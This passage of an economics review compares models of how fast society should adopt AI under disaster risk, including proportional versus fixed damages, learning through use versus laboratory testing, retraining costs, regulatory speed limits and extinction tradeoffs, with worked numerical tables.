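Acemoglu and Lensman also assume large damages in every sector. In their example, damages range from one to five times what the technology produces, which they justify by their interest in serious potential harms. In sectors where damages are smaller than output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead. They add that if the size of the damages is uncertain, any chance of large damages lengthens the best delay, even if the expected damages are small.

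Damages on this scale have a strange implication. Suppose that every sector has adopted the technology when the disaster strikes. Half of them return to the old technology. The other half are stuck, with average damages of three times output, so each loses twice Q_N a year on balance. For the economy as a whole, output minus damages is

½Q_O − Q_N,

which is negative, because Q_N is larger than Q_O by then. Society would lose more each year than it produces. Material losses can't do that for long, so most of the damages must be harms of another kind, converted into goods. Some of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples fit this reading, such as disinformation that weakens democracy.

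Converting such harms into goods requires an exchange rate, and Acemoglu and Lensman hold it constant at one. Their planner is indifferent to risk and values an extra unit of output as much in a rich society as in a poor one. Jones found that the second assumption matters a great deal when the danger is extinction. With logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, large gains from AI could justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster than that as people get richer, the acceptable risk is far lower.

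Dropping this premise could strengthen or weaken the proportional result. A planner who dislikes risk would be more reluctant to expose many sectors to the same disaster. But with logarithmic utility, losing a tenth of consumption reduces welfare by the same amount at any level of income. A disaster that took a constant share of consumption would then reduce welfare no more after decades of growth than before, even though the amount of goods lost had grown in proportion. Faster progress would therefore no longer increase the loss from getting stuck, which is how it slows adoption in the model.

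### A disaster date that adoption cannot change

In the model, the timing of a disaster does not depend on how many sectors use the technology. Limiting adoption reduces the number of sectors exposed to a disaster but not the chance that one occurs, so the planner can consider each sector separately. If wider use made a disaster more likely, each sector that adopted the technology would increase the danger to all the others, and equation 7 would leave out this added danger.

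A fixed date also means that slower adoption does not delay the discovery of harm. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and finds that the case for delay is weaker if harms are discovered only through use.

Waiting changes nothing else for the planner, so the damages δ_i and the chance of getting stuck, η, stay the same. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that scaling up a technology slowly can also give people time to make it less harmful, through new institutions or technical safeguards. In Gan's model, too, accumulated safety research reduces the hazard. Either effect would give the planner another reason to wait at first, though Acemoglu and Lensman note that if regulation could prevent misuse, faster adoption might be better.

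### Which changes the result survives

Acemoglu and Lensman tested several variations themselves. The results are identical if each sector faces its own disaster rather than a shared one, as long as beliefs fall in the same way. They also hold if sectors differ in productivity and the chance of getting stuck, as well as in damages. Each sector then has its own threshold, which responds to growth as L does. All three parts of Proposition 2, including the fall to zero, hold when sectors differ only in productivity.

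All of these variations keep damages both proportional to capability and at least as large as output.

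## Fixed damages: faster progress, faster adoption

Some harms may stay the same size however good the technology gets. In their online appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman replace the damage term δ_i Q_N with a constant, Δ_i, so that a sector still using the new technology after a disaster loses the same amount every year. They leave the rest of the model unchanged, including the planner's beliefs and the chance of getting stuck. Faster progress then speeds up adoption at every date.

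### Going back to a harmful technology

With large proportional damages, a sector that can leave the new technology after a disaster leaves it for good. With fixed damages, it leaves only for a while. Output from the new technology keeps growing and the harm does not, so the technology eventually becomes worth using again in spite of the harm. The planner returns to it after T̄ years, where

α_i Q_N e^(g_N T̄) − Δ_i = Q_O e^(g_O T̄).

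The left side is the new technology's output by then, minus the harm, and the right side is the old technology's output. If the left side is already at least as large as the right when the disaster strikes, T̄ is zero and the sector never leaves.

In an example sector, each technology produces 1 a year at the start and a disaster would cause damage of 3 a year. If the new technology grows at 2.6%, the planner returns to it in about year 80, when it produces 7.9 and the old one 4.9. At 3.8% growth, she returns in about year 45. These dates don't depend on when the disaster strikes, so a disaster in year 30 would keep the sector on the old technology for about 50 years in the slower case and about 15 in the faster one.

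### The condition for adopting

Before a disaster, the planner should use the new technology in sector i if

α_i Q_N − Q_O > μλη_i ∫₀^T̄ e^(−ρt) [Q_O e^(g_O t) − (α_i Q_N e^(g_N t) − Δ_i)] dt.

This is condition B3 in the appendix. It differs from equation 7 only in the cost of getting stuck. The integral adds up that cost, which each year is the old technology's output minus the new technology's output after the harm.

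The sum stops at T̄ because from then on a sector free to choose would pick the same technology that a stuck sector has to use. Being stuck therefore causes losses only until T̄, whereas in equation 7 the losses continue forever. Faster growth reduces both the loss in each year and the number of years with losses.

To find total adoption, Acemoglu and Lensman again look for a damage threshold, L. Their condition B4 sets the two sides of B3 equal and replaces Δ_i with L. L has no simple formula because it also determines T̄, but the equation has exactly one solution at each date.

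According to their Proposition B.4, L rises with α, Q_N and g_N, and falls with g_O, λ, μ and Q_O. Compared with Proposition 1, g_N is the only growth rate whose effect changes direction. The threshold now also depends on how much the two technologies produce, not just the ratio of their outputs, because a harm of 3 a year matters less to a sector that produces 10 than to one that produces 1.

Proposition B.4 gives the effect of a higher growth rate at given levels of productivity. Over time, faster growth also raises Q_N, which raises L further. These two effects reinforce each other when damages are fixed, so the adoption curves for the two growth rates never cross. The curves do cross when damages are proportional and large, because the effects then oppose each other.

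### One sector under both assumptions

The next table shows the planner's choice in year 10 for a sector whose damages would start at three times its output. It uses the parameters of the numerical example, with each technology's initial output set to 1.

| Year 10 | New technology growing at 2.6% | New technology growing at 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output from using it | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Cost of getting stuck, fixed damages | 59 | 38 |
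| Expected loss per year, fixed damages | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Cost of getting stuck, proportional damages | 246 | 1,523 |
| Expected loss per year, proportional damages | 0.81 | 5.01 |

Faster growth triples the extra output whether damages are fixed or proportional. If damages are fixed, it also cuts the cost of getting stuck by about a third, so the sector should already be using the faster technology but not the slower one. If damages are proportional, faster growth multiplies that cost by six, and the sector should wait to adopt either technology.

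Repeating this comparison year by year gives the sector's adoption dates. With proportional damages, the sector adopts in about year 35 if the technology grows at 2.6% and year 48 if it grows at 3.8%. With fixed damages, it adopts in about year 16 at the slower rate and year 7 at the faster one. Faster progress therefore delays adoption by 13 years when damages are proportional and brings it forward by nine when they are fixed, even though a disaster is equally likely in both cases and would do the same harm at the start.

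The larger gain accounts for most of the nine years. If faster growth raised the extra output but left the cost of getting stuck the same as in the slower case, the sector would adopt just before year 9. The lower cost brings adoption forward by only about two more years.

### Adoption across the economy

Acemoglu and Lensman plot total adoption with fixed damages in their Figure B.1. Damages range from 1 to 5 across sectors, so each sector starts with the same damages as in the main example. The table gives the adoption dates of the safest, middle and most dangerous sectors under both assumptions.

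| Damages at the start | Fixed, 2.6% growth | Fixed, 3.8% growth | Proportional, 2.6% growth | Proportional, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 8 | Year 2 | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| 3 | Year 16 | Year 7 | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| 5 | Year 21 | Year 10 | Year 43 | Year 59 |

With fixed damages, all sectors have adopted the technology before half have adopted it under proportional damages. The planner still waits at first and still starts with the safest sectors, but she waits much less because the potential loss no longer grows while she does.

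Larger fixed damages delay adoption of both technologies, but the sector should still adopt the faster one first. For example, if a disaster cost the sector 30 times its initial output every year, the sector should adopt the faster technology in about year 26 and the slower one in about year 39.

The result is also more robust than the one for proportional damages. In that case, raising the discount rate to 5%, letting stuck sectors escape and ignoring losses after a century each made the faster technology reach full adoption first. None of these changes could reverse the order with fixed damages, because faster growth reduces the loss in every year that the integral covers.

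This result holds even if growth exceeds the discount rate. The top of McKinsey's range implies growth of 5.6%, for which equation 8 has no meaningful solution. With fixed damages of 3, the sector should adopt such a technology after about three years. The present value of its future output would be infinite, but a stuck sector and a free one would differ only until about year 28, so the loss from getting stuck would be finite.

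### Small damages that grow with capability

Damages can also grow in proportion to capability and stay below output. Acemoglu and Lensman cover this case in Proposition 4 of the article. Among sectors with small damages, faster growth of the new technology increases adoption at every date, and faster growth of the old one reduces it.

After a disaster, a sector with small damages also leaves the new technology only temporarily. Suppose damages are half of output. The new technology is worth using again once it produces twice as much as the old one, which takes about 116 years at 2.6% growth and 39 years at 3.8%. If the disaster struck in year 2, the loss from getting stuck would be about 17 at the slower rate and 8 at the faster one. The sector should adopt after about eight and a half years at the slower rate and two years at the faster one.

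Some delay is still worthwhile, because a stuck sector would do worse than a free one until the new technology was far enough ahead. But adoption no longer falls to zero as growth approaches the discount rate. The present values of the stuck and free sectors' future output both become infinite, but the difference between them stays finite. In the numerical example, every sector with damages below output would adopt within about eight years even at that limit. Acemoglu and Lensman show that some of these sectors would wait longer if the new technology started far enough behind the old one.

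Their Figure C.1 combines small and large damages by spreading them evenly from 0 to 5 times output. Damages are small in a fifth of the sectors (the appendix's figure of a sixth is an arithmetic error). These sectors have all adopted by about year 9 if the technology grows at 3.8% and year 18 if it grows at 2.6%. Adoption of the faster-growing technology stays ahead until about year 22, when roughly a quarter of all sectors have adopted in either case. From then on the slower-growing technology spreads faster, because the sectors still waiting have large damages.

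### What determines the direction

Whether faster progress speeds up or slows down adoption depends on whether extra capability adds more output or more harm in a stuck sector. It adds more harm if damages are proportional and large, but not if they are fixed or if they are proportional and small. In a footnote to the 2023 working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman say their main result holds because, after a disaster, output minus damages falls as the technology improves.

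If damages grow more slowly than capability, extra capability can add more harm than output at first and less later. Suppose damages start at three times output and grow with an exponent of 0.5, so they double when capability quadruples. Extra capability then adds more harm than output until capability reaches 2.25 times its initial level, and less after that.

Applying the same condition to damages of this kind gives the following adoption dates.

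| Exponent θ | New technology growing at 2.6% | New technology growing at 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed) | Year 16 | Year 7 |
| 0.5 | Year 22 | Year 11 |
| 0.9 | Year 31 | Year 24 |
| 1 (proportional) | Year 35 | Year 48 |

Even with an exponent of 0.9, the sector should adopt the faster technology first. The order changes only at an exponent of about 0.96. So even though damages in this sector start well above output, they change the order only if they grow almost exactly in proportion to capability, or faster.

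The range is so narrow because the planner cares about the distant future. With an exponent of 0.9, output in the faster case doesn't overtake damages for about 289 years. But growth almost offsets discounting at 3.8%, so the technology's output in that year still counts for more than half as much as its output today. The enormous gains after that weigh heavily in her decision, as the enormous losses do when damages are strictly proportional.

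Damages can also grow over time without growing with the technology. People may value clean air or a working democracy more as they get richer, as in Weitzman's comparison of climate damages. If the harm starts at 3 and grows at 2% a year, as the old technology does, the sector should adopt in about year 27 in the slower case and year 11 in the faster one. Faster progress speeds up adoption because it doesn't affect the harm. But if most people's incomes came to depend on the new technology, the value they place on avoiding the harm would grow with the technology's capability, and the case would be closer to proportional damages.

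### Retraining as a cost of speed

Damages that don't grow with a technology's benefits can arise without a disaster. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, modeled workers who lose their jobs to AI and have to retrain before they can find new ones. Instructors and training places are scarce, so only so many workers can finish each year. If firms adopt AI faster, the same number of workers lose their jobs in a shorter time, so the queue for retraining gets longer and more people give up and leave the labor force.

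Levy Yeyati compares two transitions in which AI eventually takes over 35% of labor tasks. Adoption rises from 10% to 90% of its final level in 14.6 years in one transition and 4.4 years in the other. In the main scenario, the retraining system can handle up to 2.6% of the workforce a year, which matches the peak flow of displaced workers in the slower transition. In that transition, 8% of displaced workers leave the labor force for good, compared with 26% in the faster one.

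In return for the costs of a faster transition, the economy reaches the same final level of productivity sooner. This benefit grows with the amount AI will eventually raise labor productivity, but the costs do not depend on that amount. A larger productivity gain therefore favors a faster transition, just as greater capability favors faster adoption when damages are fixed.

The faster, 4.4-year transition is worthwhile if the remaining productivity gain exceeds 7.2%, assuming the time of people who stop working has some value. If only market output counts, the threshold rises to 12%. Halving the transition again, to 2.2 years, would require a gain of 11% with that time valued. Levy Yeyati takes a low scenario of 4.1% and a high scenario of 9.4% from OECD estimates. At the main scenario's retraining capacity, a 9.4% gain would justify the 4.4-year transition but not the 2.2-year one, and a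 4.1% gain would justify neither.

If the productivity gain from AI is above some threshold, adopting it everywhere at once would be at least as good as any gradual transition. Levy Yeyati derives this threshold mathematically but does not estimate its value. The gain is a one-time rise in the level of productivity, so whether it exceeds the threshold depends on how good the technology will eventually be, not how fast it improves.

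The costs are also fixed only for a given amount of automation. If AI eventually took over 45% of tasks instead of 25%, the gain needed to justify the 4.4-year transition would rise from 3.8% to 9.9%, a 2.6-fold increase for 1.8 times as much automation. A more capable technology that also replaced more workers might therefore call for a slower transition, unless its productivity gains grew faster than the number of jobs it took over.

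Scarcer retraining doesn't always strengthen the case for going slowly. Halving the retraining system's capacity raises the required gain from 7.2% to 9%, but at the lowest capacity Levy Yeyati considers, the required gain falls back to 7.6%. At that capacity, so many workers would give up even in the slower transition that speeding it up would do less additional harm.

### Reasons to wait that do not depend on growing damages

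Faster progress can be a reason to wait even when no disaster is possible. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm deciding when to commit to an AI system that it cannot easily replace. Rapid progress makes AI more valuable, but not necessarily the system on sale today. Committing early makes sense if the system is already profitable, the firm learns a lot from using it, and the system can incorporate later advances. Otherwise the firm may do better to run a small pilot or wait for a better system.

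This reason to wait cannot arise in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, because every sector that uses the new technology receives each improvement automatically and, before a disaster, can switch between the old and new technologies at no cost. Proposition B.4 therefore applies better to software that its supplier continuously updates than to a factory built around one generation of machines.

The harm in the appendix also lasts forever once it begins. Koh and Sanguanmoo sketch an alternative in which people can eventually make a dangerous technology safe, but are less likely to do so in any given period if it is already used on a large scale. If society could repair the harm, getting stuck would be less harmful. But the planner would also have a reason to keep the scale small while people worked on the repair, even if the damages were fixed in size.

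### Are the damages from AI proportional?

Acemoglu and Lensman think proportional damages are the more natural assumption for many feared dangers of AI. They reason that a disaster would involve people misusing the technology's capabilities, so better capabilities would do more harm. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* compares this to the internal combustion engine and the transistor, which were as productive for harmful purposes as for useful ones.

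A system that writes more persuasively can probably spread more effective disinformation, and one that is better at finding software flaws can attack more targets. This is a good argument against strictly fixed damages, but a weaker one for proportional damages, because it doesn't show how much the harm grows when capability doubles.

In the 2023 working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman wrote that the damages from disinformation "will be proportional to how good these capabilities are". In the published article, they wrote only that the damages would be higher if AI could generate better language. The later claim is easier to accept, but it is compatible with an exponent of 0.5 or 0.9, and at either value the sector in the table above should adopt the faster technology first.

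Their other examples also suggest limits to the harm. Mass unemployment can't put more people out of work than have jobs. Losses from cyberattacks that disrupt production might grow with the economy, but they can't exceed total output. Unless an attack on one sector spreads to others, its damages would be proportional but small, the case Proposition 4 covers. Language models in schools could at worst cancel out what students would otherwise have learned.

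Large proportional damages are most plausible for a technology that people can use to do harm far beyond the sector that adopted it. The sector's own output does not limit such damages, which might keep growing as long as there was more to destroy. Even then, the assumption of proportional damages has to hold for a very long time to produce the result, and Acemoglu and Lensman do not estimate how fast any of the harms they mention would grow.

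## How society learns about the danger, and whether it can turn back

The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model learns with time, whether or not any sector uses the new technology, and the best adoption dates depend heavily on this. If the planner's belief instead stayed at 20% forever, the dates would change for the sector whose damages start at three times its output. With proportional damages, the best date would move from year 35 to about year 246 for the slower-growing technology, and from year 48 to never for the faster-growing one. With fixed damages, it would move from year 16 to year 24 for the slower one and from year 7 to year 9 for the faster one.

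Faster progress would still delay adoption in the first of these examples and bring it forward in the second. But if people learn about a danger only by using the technology, they learn nothing by waiting, and the direction of this effect can change.

### Harm that only use reveals

Gans models this kind of learning in two periods. In each, the planner chooses how widely to use the technology, from 0 (nowhere) to 1 (everywhere). Each unit of use brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, damage d. Both are the same in each period, so capability plays no role. A harmful technology does damage from the start, but the planner may not notice. Her chance of finding out by the end of the first period equals x₁, the extent of use in that period. If she uses the technology in 60% of the economy, she has a 60% chance of discovering any harm, but she learns nothing if she doesn't use it.

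Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 3, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first (β = 0.9). A planner who could learn nothing would adopt the technology if the chance of harm, μ, were below 33%, because the expected damage, 3μ, would be less than the benefit.

Learning makes her bolder if she can turn back. At a 40% chance of harm, using the technology everywhere for one period brings a benefit of 1 and expected damage of 1.2, a net loss of 0.2. Afterwards she knows for certain whether it is harmful. There is a 60% chance that it is safe and she can keep the benefit, which is worth 0.54 today. Otherwise she stops. The trial is therefore worth 0.34 on balance. In general, full use is worthwhile if

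b − μd + β(1 − μ)b > 0, or μ < (1 + β)b/(d + βb).

This gives a cutoff of about 49%. The article's 2024 manuscript has d − βb in the denominator, which would make the cutoff 90%, but its own payoffs imply d + βb. Some of its formulas for irreversible adoption contain similar errors, so the figures below also come from the payoffs.

### Use that cannot be undone

If adoption is irreversible, whatever the planner adopts in the first period stays in use in the second, even if it proves harmful. Her expected payoff from a first step of x₁, followed by full adoption if no harm appears, is

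(x₁ + β)(b − μd) + βμ(d − b)x₁(1 − x₁).

The first term is what she would expect from the same plan without learning anything. The second is the value of what she learns. If the technology is harmful, she finds out with probability x₁, and can then keep it out of the remaining 1 − x₁ of the economy. This value is greatest when x₁ is one half. A smaller step reveals too little, and a larger one leaves too little to protect. The best first step is

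x₁ = ½ + (b − μd)/(2βμ(d − b)),

up to a maximum of 1. Adopting everywhere at once is right only if the chance of harm is below about 21%. At 30%, the planner should start with about 59% of the economy. If no harm appears, her belief falls to 15% and she adopts everywhere else. This plan is worth 0.28, compared with 0.19 for full adoption at once.

The same reasoning makes a pessimistic planner less cautious. At a 36% chance of harm, a planner who could learn nothing would never adopt the technology, but one who learns from use should adopt it in 44% of the economy, even though she can't undo the adoption. This is because a first period without harm would justify adopting it everywhere. If the chance of harm is above about 37.5%, she should not adopt it at all.

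### What a laboratory can find

In Gans's version of learning with time, a laboratory has a fixed chance of finding any harm, no matter how widely people use the technology. The table compares the best first-period adoption under each assumption when that chance is one half.

| Chance of harm | No learning | From use, reversible | From use, irreversible | From the laboratory, reversible | From the laboratory, irreversible |
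|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% | 100% | 0% |
| 36% | 0% | 100% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If adoption is irreversible and the chance of harm is 30%, a planner who can study the danger in a laboratory should wait for the results before adopting the technology anywhere. This is the precautionary motive in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Under the same conditions, a planner who can learn only by using the technology should already be using it in more than half the economy.

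Which assumption is more realistic depends on the harm. Gans expects laboratory tests to work well when a product behaves the same way in the test as outside it, as with medicines or building materials. They work less well when the harm depends on how people adapt. A new social media algorithm may look harmless at first and change behavior only after it is widely deployed. Generative AI may demotivate students in the short run but give them personalized help later, so an early test could also make a useful technology look harmful.

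Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, adds worker replacement to the harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. It concludes that a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms during it. This is a sound objection to assuming that people will learn about harms just by waiting, but Gans doesn't estimate how often tests miss real harms or how quickly use reveals them.

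Some testing falls between a laboratory and a full release. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) studies regulation when people are uncertain and disagree about the risks. According to Gans, its model includes a kind of beta testing that produces evidence without adoption and can cost very little if the test is kept small.

### The value of a small trial

Gans's model understates what a small trial can achieve, because it assumes that a trial in 5% of the economy has only a 5% chance of revealing harm. Many harms would show up much sooner. If a new teaching tool made students learn less, a trial in a few hundred schools might be enough to show it.

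Suppose instead that a trial in 5% of the economy has an 80% chance of revealing any harm, with everything else unchanged, including irreversibility. At a 30% chance of harm, the trial is worth 0.51, almost twice as much as starting with 59% in the original model. It remains worthwhile up to a 64% chance of harm, compared with 37.5% in the original. The case for a small trial therefore depends on how much it reveals for its size. A pessimist may have good reason to run a small trial even if she would be right to reject a large rollout.

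With more than two periods, the planner can also expand in steps. *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature* (Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues, 2024) studies an investor who learns a project's value faster by investing more and cannot take the money back. Under some conditions on how learning speeds up with investment, the best strategy is to invest gradually, adding more when the evidence becomes favorable enough. So gradual adoption can be right even if society learns nothing by waiting alone.

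### Learning from use when capability grows

Gans holds benefits and damages constant, and Acemoglu and Lensman leave learning from use to future work. The calculation below combines the two approaches by letting capability grow between Gans's two periods. It is an inference from his model, not a published result. The benefit per unit of use grows with capability, while damage per unit either grows in the same proportion or stays at 3. The table gives the highest chance of harm at which the planner should adopt everywhere in the first period.

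| Adoption and damages | Capability unchanged | Capability doubles | Capability quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, proportional damages | 49% | 58% | 70% |
| Reversible, fixed damages | 49% | 48% | 33% |
| Irreversible, proportional damages | 21% | 15% | 10% |
| Irreversible, fixed damages | 21% | 26% | 33% |

With irreversible adoption, the directions are the same as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

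When adoption is reversible, large increases in capability have the opposite effect, favoring early use if damages are proportional and discouraging it if damages are fixed. Early use then helps the planner learn whether the technology is harmful, and this information is more valuable when more depends on it. If damages are proportional, a more capable technology will bring larger gains if it is safe and larger losses if it is not. If damages are fixed, a technology that improves enough will be worth using whether it is harmful or not, so there is less reason to find out early. With fixed damages, though, the cutoff rises before it falls, peaking at about 56% when capability grows by two thirds.

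When damages grow in proportion to capability, an early trial also leads to a smaller expected loss than a later one. At a 40% chance of harm, using the technology everywhere for one period produces an expected net loss of 0.2 at the initial capability and 0.8 once capability has quadrupled. If damages are fixed, the later trial produces no net loss, because the benefit has by then risen to 4, which exceeds even the full damage of 3.

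Waiting for laboratory results can still be better than a full trial if the laboratory is reliable enough. At a 40% chance of harm, with reversible adoption and constant capability, the laboratory would have to detect harm, when it exists, more than about 72% of the time. If capability is about to quadruple and damages grow in proportion to it, the required rate rises to about 93%, because missing a danger or wrongly giving up a safe technology would then cause larger losses.

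The advantage of an early trial can disappear if the trial is irreversible. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a stuck sector keeps receiving improvements, and its damages grow with them. For the example sector in the faster case, the cost in today's terms is 1,050 if it gets stuck at the start and 994 if it gets stuck in year 20, so starting with a weak system saves nothing. If the sector were stuck with the original system, without the later improvements, its output and damages would stay constant, and the cost would be only 100. An early trial therefore costs little if people can end it, or at least stop the system from becoming more capable.

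There are other reasons to start early on a small scale. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a pilot builds a firm's skills instead of revealing harm, and faster progress can make those skills more valuable. In Gan's model, researchers learn how to make AI safer, not whether it is dangerous. Safety research may be more productive later, when models are better, but waiting leaves the earlier stages of development unprotected.

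### Keeping a way back

Reversibility therefore affects the size of the loss and can also determine whether faster progress is a reason to start sooner or later. Reversibility is also partly a matter of choice. Gans points out that a regulator can move people away from a harmful technology only if there is a workable alternative. By the time the harm appears, the dominant design may be so far ahead that nobody can easily replace it. His example is nuclear power, where military requirements influenced early reactor choices that might have been different if safety and efficiency had come first. Public funding for less popular designs could preserve an alternative, even if few people use it at first.

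After people stop using a technology, the knowledge of how to build it remains. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, treats research as irreversible for this reason, giving the example of knowing how to build bombs. A published method for making a weapon remains available to anyone who has read it. A school may therefore be able to reverse a chatbot trial by ending it, even though the research behind the chatbot is irreversible.

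### Danger beyond an unknown level

We can learn about a strong system from an early trial on a weak one only if both share the same danger, and some dangers might appear only above a certain level of capability. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, study a general version of this problem, with climate change and pandemics as their main applications. A planner raises or lowers a quantity, such as cumulative emissions or the number of people infected. Passing an unknown threshold triggers a catastrophe, which arrives only after a random delay. Liski and Salanié compare the planner to a skater on thin ice, who may still have time to turn back after the first crack, except that the planner can't observe when she has passed the threshold.

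In this model, success at one level does not make the next step safer. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. Going from 0 to 1 has a 10% chance of crossing it. If level 5 has proved safe, going from 5 to 6 has a 20% chance, because the threshold must lie in the remaining half of the range. A long record of harmless weak systems would then give little assurance that a stronger one is safe.

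Because of the delay, a catastrophe may already have been triggered. Liski and Salanié call the probability of this the legacy of the past, π. It falls during years without a catastrophe if the planner stops trying new levels. If a step has a 20% chance of triggering a catastrophe and the average delay is 20 years, the legacy after that step falls exactly as the belief does in Acemoglu and Lensman's example. Learning with time can therefore follow a risky step, while people wait to see its consequences. The legacy is larger if they reached the current level quickly than if they reached it slowly, because the latest steps have had less time to show their effects.

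The expected cost of going slightly further, per unit of the level, is

k[(1 − π)hC + πC′].

C is the loss from a catastrophe at the current level, C′ is how much that loss rises with each further unit, and h is the chance per unit of crossing the threshold if it is still ahead. The factor k discounts the loss for the delay. The first term in the brackets covers the possibility of triggering a catastrophe, and the second covers the possibility of worsening one that is already coming.

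Take level 4 in the example, where h is one sixth, and let C be 120. The table leaves out the discount for delay.

| Chance that a catastrophe is already coming | Cost per further unit, fixed damages | Cost per further unit, proportional damages |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 10 | 25 |
| 100% | 0 | 30 |

If damages are fixed, the planner becomes less cautious as she grows more certain that a catastrophe is coming. Holding back would no longer reduce the harm, so she may as well enjoy the benefits while they last. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. If damages rise steeply with the level, she becomes more cautious. She may retreat to reduce the harm, wait while the legacy falls, and then return to the earlier level. In one of their pandemic simulations, a planner who gives great weight to deaths starts with 230 infected people and imposes a complete lockdown. If no catastrophe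 follows, she gradually lets infections return to 230.

Proportional damages do not always rise steeply enough to make the planner more cautious as the legacy grows. In the example with a threshold between 0 and 10, they do so only below level 5. Above that level, the risk of crossing the threshold outweighs the increase in damages, so a larger legacy reduces the expected harm from going further. Applying the model to technology is also an inference, since its planner can lower the level before the catastrophe arrives. Society might be able to reduce the number of sectors using a technology, but it could hardly reduce what engineers know.

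### A speed limit when people learn both ways

In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, revised June 2026), a firm chooses a technology's level in each period and can never lower it. Both a higher level and the passage of time can bring new information, and the two may interact. For example, a side effect might become visible only after enough time has passed. A higher level makes a good technology more valuable and a bad one more harmful.

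Their result does not require damages to be proportional to the level. The harm can grow faster or more slowly, but it can't be the same at every level. The value of a given level also stays constant over time, so the model has no separate rate of technical progress and can't be used to determine whether faster progress calls for slower adoption. It is about how a regulator can control a firm that may know more than she does and cares less about the harm.

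Her best rule is to limit the firm in each period to the level she would choose herself using only her own information, and to revise future limits as she learns more. The firm can choose any level below the limit and pays nothing. In Gans's irreversible example with a 30% chance of harm, this would mean a limit of 59% in the first period and no limit in the second if no harm appeared.

The rule works because the firm is keener to expand than society is. If the firm stays below the limit to keep its options open, that caution is worth at least as much to society. The regulator can therefore leave the decision to the firm without knowing what the firm has learned. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, under their assumptions, no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows and however strongly it favors expansion. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels,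 this is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say how strict the limit should be for AI. They write that, with hindsight, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments "seems premature", because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling them up. This record is less reassuring if harms are slow to appear. If serious harms take ten years on average, three years without one after a rapid expansion would only lower the chance that one is already coming from 20% to about 16%.

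## Extinction and other losses measured in welfare

Whether human extinction is a fixed or growing loss depends on the unit we measure it in. The number of deaths is fixed, because a more capable technology could not kill more people than everyone. But if progress makes people richer, they would give up more goods to avoid the same chance of dying, so the loss measured in goods grows.

Acemoglu and Lensman's planner measures gains and losses in goods, while Jones measures them in welfare and assumes that each extra unit of consumption adds less welfare as people get richer.

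### When to stop

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the working paper behind the 2024 article, supposes that society can use AI to grow quickly at some risk of extinction. Using it for T years raises yearly consumption per person from c₀ to

c = c₀e^(gT),

and humanity survives with probability

S = e^(−δT).

The growth rate while AI is in use is g, and δ is the hazard rate of extinction (not the damages δ_i in Acemoglu and Lensman's model). The planner chooses T, and if humanity survives, consumption stays at its new level forever. Jones assumes for simplicity that all the growth and risk arrive at once, so T could also represent how intensively society uses AI.

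To compare a year's growth with a year's risk, Jones uses the value of a year of life, expressed in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c).

The numerator, u(c), is the welfare from living for a year at consumption c, where death counts as zero. Dividing it by u′(c), the welfare from one more unit of consumption, converts that welfare into units of consumption. Dividing by c then expresses the result as a multiple of yearly consumption. In the United States, the life of a 40-year-old is typically valued at $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

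Another year of use is worth the risk as long as δv(c) is less than g. The planner should therefore stop at the level of consumption c* where

v(c*) = g/δ.

If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% hazard rate, g/δ is 10. The planner should start using AI, because a year of life is worth only six years of consumption (v = 6), and stop once it is worth ten. The discount rate and population size do not affect this rule, because everyone who would gain from the growth would also lose from extinction. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, by contrast, the results depend heavily on the discount rate.

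How soon v reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a parameter γ. Logarithmic utility corresponds to γ = 1. With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1,

u(c) = 7 − 1/c and v(c) = 7c − 1.

The constant 7 makes v equal to 6 today. It is also the most welfare anyone can get from a year, so even infinite consumption would raise people's welfare by only a sixth.

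### The same loss in two units

With γ = 2, v reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%. The table shows how the gain from growth and the expected loss from extinction change as consumption rises. Both recur in every later year, so the amounts are for one of those years.

| | At the start | When the planner stops | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | $40,000 | $62,900 | +57% |
| Welfare from a year of life | 6.00 | 6.36 | +6% |
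| Value of a year of life in goods | $240,000 | $629,000 | +162% |
| Gain from another year of use, in welfare | 0.100 | 0.064 | −36% |
| Expected loss from another year of use, in welfare | 0.060 | 0.064 | +6% |
| Gain from another year of use, in goods | $4,000 | $6,290 | +57% |
| Expected loss from another year of use, in goods | $2,400 | $6,290 | +162% |

Measured in welfare, the loss from extinction is almost fixed. If consumption grows in step with capability, the loss at first grows as capability raised to a power of about 0.17, and this exponent then falls toward zero. Measured in goods, the loss grows much faster than capability, with an exponent slightly above 2.

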